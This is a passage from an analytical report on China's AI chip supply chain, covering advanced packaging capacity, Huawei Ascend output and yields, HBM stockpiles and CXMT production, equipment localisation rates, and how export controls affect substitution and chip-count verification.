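| Copper wiring in polymer | Small trial runs | CoWoS-R, in volume since 2023 |
| Embedded silicon bridges | Process developed at 6 times, not yet in volume | CoWoS-L, in volume since 2024 |

SJ claims that its silicon interposers are of the same generation as those of the world leaders, which looks about right. But TSMC now uses bridges instead of silicon interposers in its largest packages, which Epoch AI expects to grow from 5.5 exposure areas in 2026 to 14 in 2028.

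Chen and Li report that SJ's planned projects will add 16,000 wafers a month of multi-die packaging and 4,000 of denser 3D stacking. The total is about a fifth of TSMC's forecast CoWoS capacity for the end of 2026, although some of the 16,000 may go to phone chips. SJ broke ground on two more plants in May and June 2026, at a cost of almost RMB 20 billion.

Its rivals are expanding too. JCET plans to spend RMB 7.8 billion (about $1.1 billion) on a Shanghai plant (Yicai, *China's Biggest Chip Packaging Firm JCET Soars on USD1.2 Billion Expansion*, 2026). Tongfu, which holds the AMD packaging licence, said in January it would raise RMB 4.4 billion (TrendForce, 2026). A 2016 filing lists Huawei's chip design arm, HiSilicon, as an important Tongfu customer, but the Jamestown Foundation found that Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether its Penang plant packages Ascend chips. Between May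 and July 2026, companies announced nearly ten large packaging projects in China, worth about RMB 40 billion (TrendForce, *Chinese Advanced Packaging Firms Kicks-Start a New Round of Capacity Expansion*, 2026).

Yield is the weaker point. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Ascend packages survive assembly, compared with more than 98% at TSMC. Each failed package also wastes its memory, so if Chinese packagers matched TSMC's yield, Huawei would get 22% more accelerators from the same number of HBM stacks.

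### How Ascend chips join dies and memory

Huawei is making three versions of its Ascend processor in 2026, and each gets its memory from a different source. The output figures are Epoch AI's median estimates.

| Chip | Logic dies | Memory | Output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 910C | Two, about 665 mm² each | 128 GB of foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950PR | Two, about 400 mm² each | 128 GB, probably not HBM | 750,000 |
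| 950DT | Same dies as the 950PR | 96 GB of HBM in four stacks | 320,000 |

Huawei probably shrank the dies because it now depends on SMIC rather than on the dies TSMC made for Sophgo. Epoch AI assumes SMIC gets a 70% yield on a 137 mm² phone processor. At the same defect density, the formula $Y = e^{-AD}$ gives a yield of about 18% for a 665 mm² die and 35% for a 400 mm² one.

Even at a 35% yield, the supply of logic dies should not limit production. A wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 mm², of which 50 would work. If a fifth of packages fail, making 1.07 million of the newer chips would take about 4,500 wafers a month. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimated that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026.

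Packaging is harder to rule out as the bottleneck. *JCET's US$1.1bn expansion shows where China's AI chip crunch is moving* (Li, 2026) and a Chinese securities report quoted by the Jamestown Foundation both place the bottleneck in packaging and testing. But Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, all with HBM, and only 750,000 of its 2026 chips are likely to have it, so the lines that handled last year's output should be able to handle this year's. Other Chinese designers are competing for the same lines, though, so packaging capacity could still be short across the industry.

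SJ's accounts also fit a shortage of parts better than a shortage of production lines. Its multi-die revenue grew by only 2.6% in the first half of 2026, and the company complained of tight supplies of "core materials." It did not name the materials, which could be substrates rather than memory.

### HBM stocks and domestic production

Epoch AI and Patel et al. both consider high-bandwidth memory (HBM) the main limit. Patel et al. estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks from abroad, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung. The 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 would be enough for 700,000 Ascend 910Cs, assuming eight stacks per chip and an 80% yield. That is nearly a year of Huawei's production at the 2025 rate.

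Epoch AI works out what was left at the start of 2026 by assuming that Huawei received 80% of the 13 million, or 10.4 million stacks. Huawei had by then made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Allowing for failed packages, these used

$$\frac{300{,}000 \times 4 + 610{,}000 \times 8}{0.8} = 7.6 \text{ million stacks}$$

The 2.8 million left in the memory stockpile would supply 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 because it thinks some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left more of the stockpile for later chips. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it infers the volume from unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

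Domestic supply comes mainly from CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimate its HBM capacity at the end of each year:

| End of year | Wafers per month for HBM |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 5,000 |
| 2026 | 30,000 |
| 2027 | 55,000 |
| 2028 | 100,000 |

Only about a quarter of this becomes usable memory. For stacks eight dies high, Wang and colleagues model a yield of 35% for making the dies and 70% for stacking them. On these figures, die yield matters more than stacking yield, although they call stacking the major obstacle. Raising the die yield to 85% would lift the overall yield from about 25% to 60%, whereas raising the stacking yield to 95% would lift it only to 33%. Good inspection and metrology tools help most with die yield, so restricting them could slow Chinese HBM production more than restricting stacking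 equipment would.

CXMT also has little commercial reason to make HBM, because ordinary DRAM currently earns higher margins and yields more than three times as many bits per wafer. CXMT's prospectus contains no dedicated HBM project, and Wang and colleagues' forecast assumes that the Chinese government will push the company to make more HBM.

Epoch AI estimates that domestic HBM will support about 240,000 Ascends in 2026. Supplying all 750,000 of the year's chips that use HBM would take about three times as much domestic memory. If CXMT's capacity grows steadily between the year-end figures, its average will be 2.4 times the 2026 level in 2027 and 4.4 times in 2028. Domestic memory could therefore replace the foreign stacks by 2028 if yields hold and Huawei doesn't put much more memory in each chip, though it probably will because rival chips are getting more.

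Huawei got around the shortage faster by designing a chip, the 950PR, that doesn't need HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM, and Epoch AI thinks it resembles the low-power memory used in phones. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C. Huawei sells it for "prefill," the stage in which a model processes a user's prompt, because that stage needs a lot of arithmetic but less data from memory.

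In September 2025, Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, half of them 950PRs. Huawei designed around the control by switching to the 950PR, which took little more than a year but lowered performance. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of what Nvidia will produce.

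### Why estimates of the localisation rate differ

The localisation rate is the share of Chinese chipmakers' equipment purchases that comes from Chinese suppliers. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) puts it at 23.2% in 2025, up from 8% in 2021, and forecasts 39% for 2030. The China Semiconductor Industry Association's figure for 2025 is 35%, up from 25% in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026).

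The two sources probably define the market differently, but this can't easily explain the whole gap. Yole Group values the Chinese market at $46.7 billion, so Chinese suppliers would have sold $10.8 billion. Financial News' *China's Semiconductor Equipment Self-Reliance Exceeds 35%* (2026) cites a Deloitte China white paper that also gives 35%. That paper values the market at $55.9 billion, which implies Chinese sales of $19.6 billion. Its market is $9.2 billion larger than Yole Group's, and its Chinese sales are $8.7 billion higher. If definitions were the only difference, Chinese companies would have to supply 95% of the extra equipment, which is implausible.

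The higher figure may count machines or orders rather than money spent. That could explain the gap in lithography, where Yole Group puts the Chinese share below 5% and the association puts it at 18%. Chinese lithography companies mostly sell simpler machines for packaging, which cost far less than ASML's scanners. If the average Chinese machine cost a quarter as much as a foreign one, 18% of the machines would account for about 5% of the spending.

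| Type of tool | Yole Group, 2025 | Chinese industry association, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | Over 30% | Over 40% |
| Inspection and metrology | About 12% | 25% |
| Lithography | Under 5% | 18% |
| All equipment | 23.2% | 35% |

The breakdown in the middle column comes from Yole Group's *Mainland China Semiconductor Equipment Industry 2026* (2026). The sources give different levels but the same order, with inspection and metrology well behind etching and ahead of lithography.

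### Chinese inspection and metrology companies

Skyverse, in Shenzhen, sells optical inspection systems and tools that measure films and surface shapes. Jingce, in Wuhan, began by testing display panels and has moved into film measurement and electron-beam tools. Both sell to Chinese fabs, but Yole Group finds that China still depends on foreign suppliers for high-end inspection and metrology.

KLA's accounts support Yole Group's estimate of 12% better than the association's 25%. Perhaps $3 billion of KLA's $4.0 billion of sales in China in 2025 was for tools. Even if KLA had been the only foreign supplier, a 25% share would mean that Chinese companies had sold about $1 billion of tools. Skyverse, one of the largest of these companies, had revenue of about RMB 1.4 billion ($190 million) in 2024. A 12% share would require at least $400 million, which a few companies of Skyverse's size could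 plausibly reach together.

The sources also disagree about the trend. TrendForce reports that the association's figure has risen since 2022 by about 10 percentage points for metrology and about 6 for lithography. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (van Gerven, 2026) reverses the two numbers, giving 6 for metrology and 10 for lithography. Metrology has therefore gained between two and three points a year. At that pace, Chinese suppliers would reach half of their home market for metrology tools between 2033 and 2038.

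Government pressure could bring that date forward. Chinese authorities reportedly require chipmakers to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from domestic suppliers, although they haven't published the rule. TrendForce's *Top Five Japanese Chip Toolmakers Reportedly See 10% China Sales Drop* (2026) mentions a target of around 70% for older processes by 2027. A fab can meet such a quota with domestic etching and cleaning tools and still buy its inspection systems from KLA, so it may help Skyverse less than it helps the etching companies.

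### How long each stage would take to replace

| Stage | Likely date | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging on silicon interposers | Already replaced, at a lower yield | SJ's current production |
| Packages as large as TSMC's in 2026 | 2028–2030 | SJ has developed the process but has no volume production |
| HBM to replace the foreign stacks used in 2026 | About 2028 | Forecasts of CXMT's capacity |
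| HBM that matches foreign suppliers | After 2030 | China's two-generation lag and low yields |
| Half of inspection and metrology tools | 2033–2038 | The association's figures, extended in a straight line |
| EUV lithography | After 2030 | Epoch AI's judgement; no Chinese machine in production |

The packaging dates are the firmest because companies have already built plants and sold products. The metrology date is the weakest, and it measures market share rather than ability. A fab could also run for years on the KLA tools it already owns. In lithography, China has yet to finish even the technology that came before EUV. Its main lithography company, SMEE, is still having its 28-nanometre immersion machine verified.

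However, China's progress in packaging depends on foreign equipment. Epoch AI lists the tools that dice, align and bond dies for stacking, and those that inspect the bonds, as free of export controls. China accounted for about 27% of sales in the first half of 2025 and 45% in the fourth quarter at Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond single dies to wafers without solder. The Chinese toolmaker Naura unveiled such a machine in March 2026, and *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that China's largest equipment companies are buying their way into the business. If governments restricted these tools now, new Chinese packaging lines would take longer to build, but existing ones would keep running.

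Huawei needs the same tools for LogicFolding, its most ambitious plan. It intends to stack logic dies to make up for SMIC's larger transistors, first in phones and then, in 2030, in an Ascend. Large dies make this difficult. With a 70% yield on phone dies, about half of all two-die stacks would have two good dies, but only 1–2% would with 800 mm² dies. Testing the dies first and bonding only good ones would avoid most of that loss, but Huawei would still have to cool the stack and supply it with power.

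### Whether controls speed up substitution

CSIS's *Designing Out U.S. Technology* takes a middle position, arguing that the October 2022 controls accelerated China's policy of developing its own technology but did not change it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reaches a similar view. CSET's data on world market shares from 2019 to 2024 allow a rough test of this view, because the controls were much stricter for some tools than for others.

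| Tool | US and allied controls | Chinese companies' share of world sales |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Strictest | Almost no change |
| Dry etching | Strict for advanced fabs | Up 9 points, to 11% |
| Testers for simple chips | Light | Up 24 points, to 69% |
| Bonding and conventional packaging | Light | Down |

Substitution appears to depend more on how hard a tool is to build than on whether it is restricted. Chinese companies gained most in simple testers, which were easy to make and which foreign companies could still sell. If controls were the main cause, the largest gains should have come where controls were strictest.

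The timing gives some support to the opposite argument. China's share of the market for polishing tools, which flatten wafers between steps, rose from 1.5% in 2022 to almost 11% in 2023, just after the first broad US controls. But Chinese fabs were also expanding quickly, and state funds had been investing in toolmakers for years. CSET's data can't separate these causes, because they come from what companies reported to TechInsights and don't show where the companies sold their tools.

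HBM is the clearest case of controls speeding up substitution. CXMT earns more from ordinary DRAM, and Wang and colleagues believe Chinese chip designers would still choose foreign HBM if they could get it. Without the controls, CXMT would probably be making less HBM.

The controls gave CXMT a reason to enter the HBM business, but that doesn't mean they backfired, because they also left Huawei with far fewer chips in the meantime. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the dies that Chinese fabs could produce. CSIS is more worried about the long-term harm to American companies' research. Which of the two effects is larger depends mostly on how long the shortage lasts, and forecasts point to several more years for HBM.

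### What outsiders lose sight of

When Huawei relied on foreign parts, its suppliers kept records of them, so analysts can put the TSMC dies at 2.9 million and the foreign HBM at 13 million stacks. They have no such records for SMIC dies or CXMT memory, and have to multiply guesses about capacity by guesses about yield. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's 2025 output at 805,000 Ascends and rejected a reported figure of 200,000. The two figures differ by 605,000, more than six times the 94,000 packages in the earlier example of a 1% gap at TSMC.

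The uncertainty will probably grow once the foreign stockpile is gone. Half of Huawei's 2026 chips already contain no HBM, so even a complete count of HBM stacks would miss them. Stock-market filings help only a little. SJ disclosed that one customer provided 74.4% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, but it did not name the customer or report how many chips SJ had packaged.

This may be acceptable to a government that wants China to have less computing power, because Huawei's output is so much smaller than Nvidia's. It is much less acceptable for a treaty that depends on counting every chip. The equivalent of 880,000 H100s could fill 88 data centres of 10 megawatts, the size that satellites can reliably find, or many more smaller ones that satellites can't reliably find.

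The orders that Besi, Disco and KLA receive for packaging tools are one of the few remaining sources of information about these plants. A ban would slow new lines but also cut off that information. Governments could instead allow the sales under the reporting conditions that BIS already applies to older equipment at one listed fab. The reports would show new packaging lines, though not how many chips they made, and Chinese buyers would accept the conditions only while foreign tools were clearly better than domestic ones.
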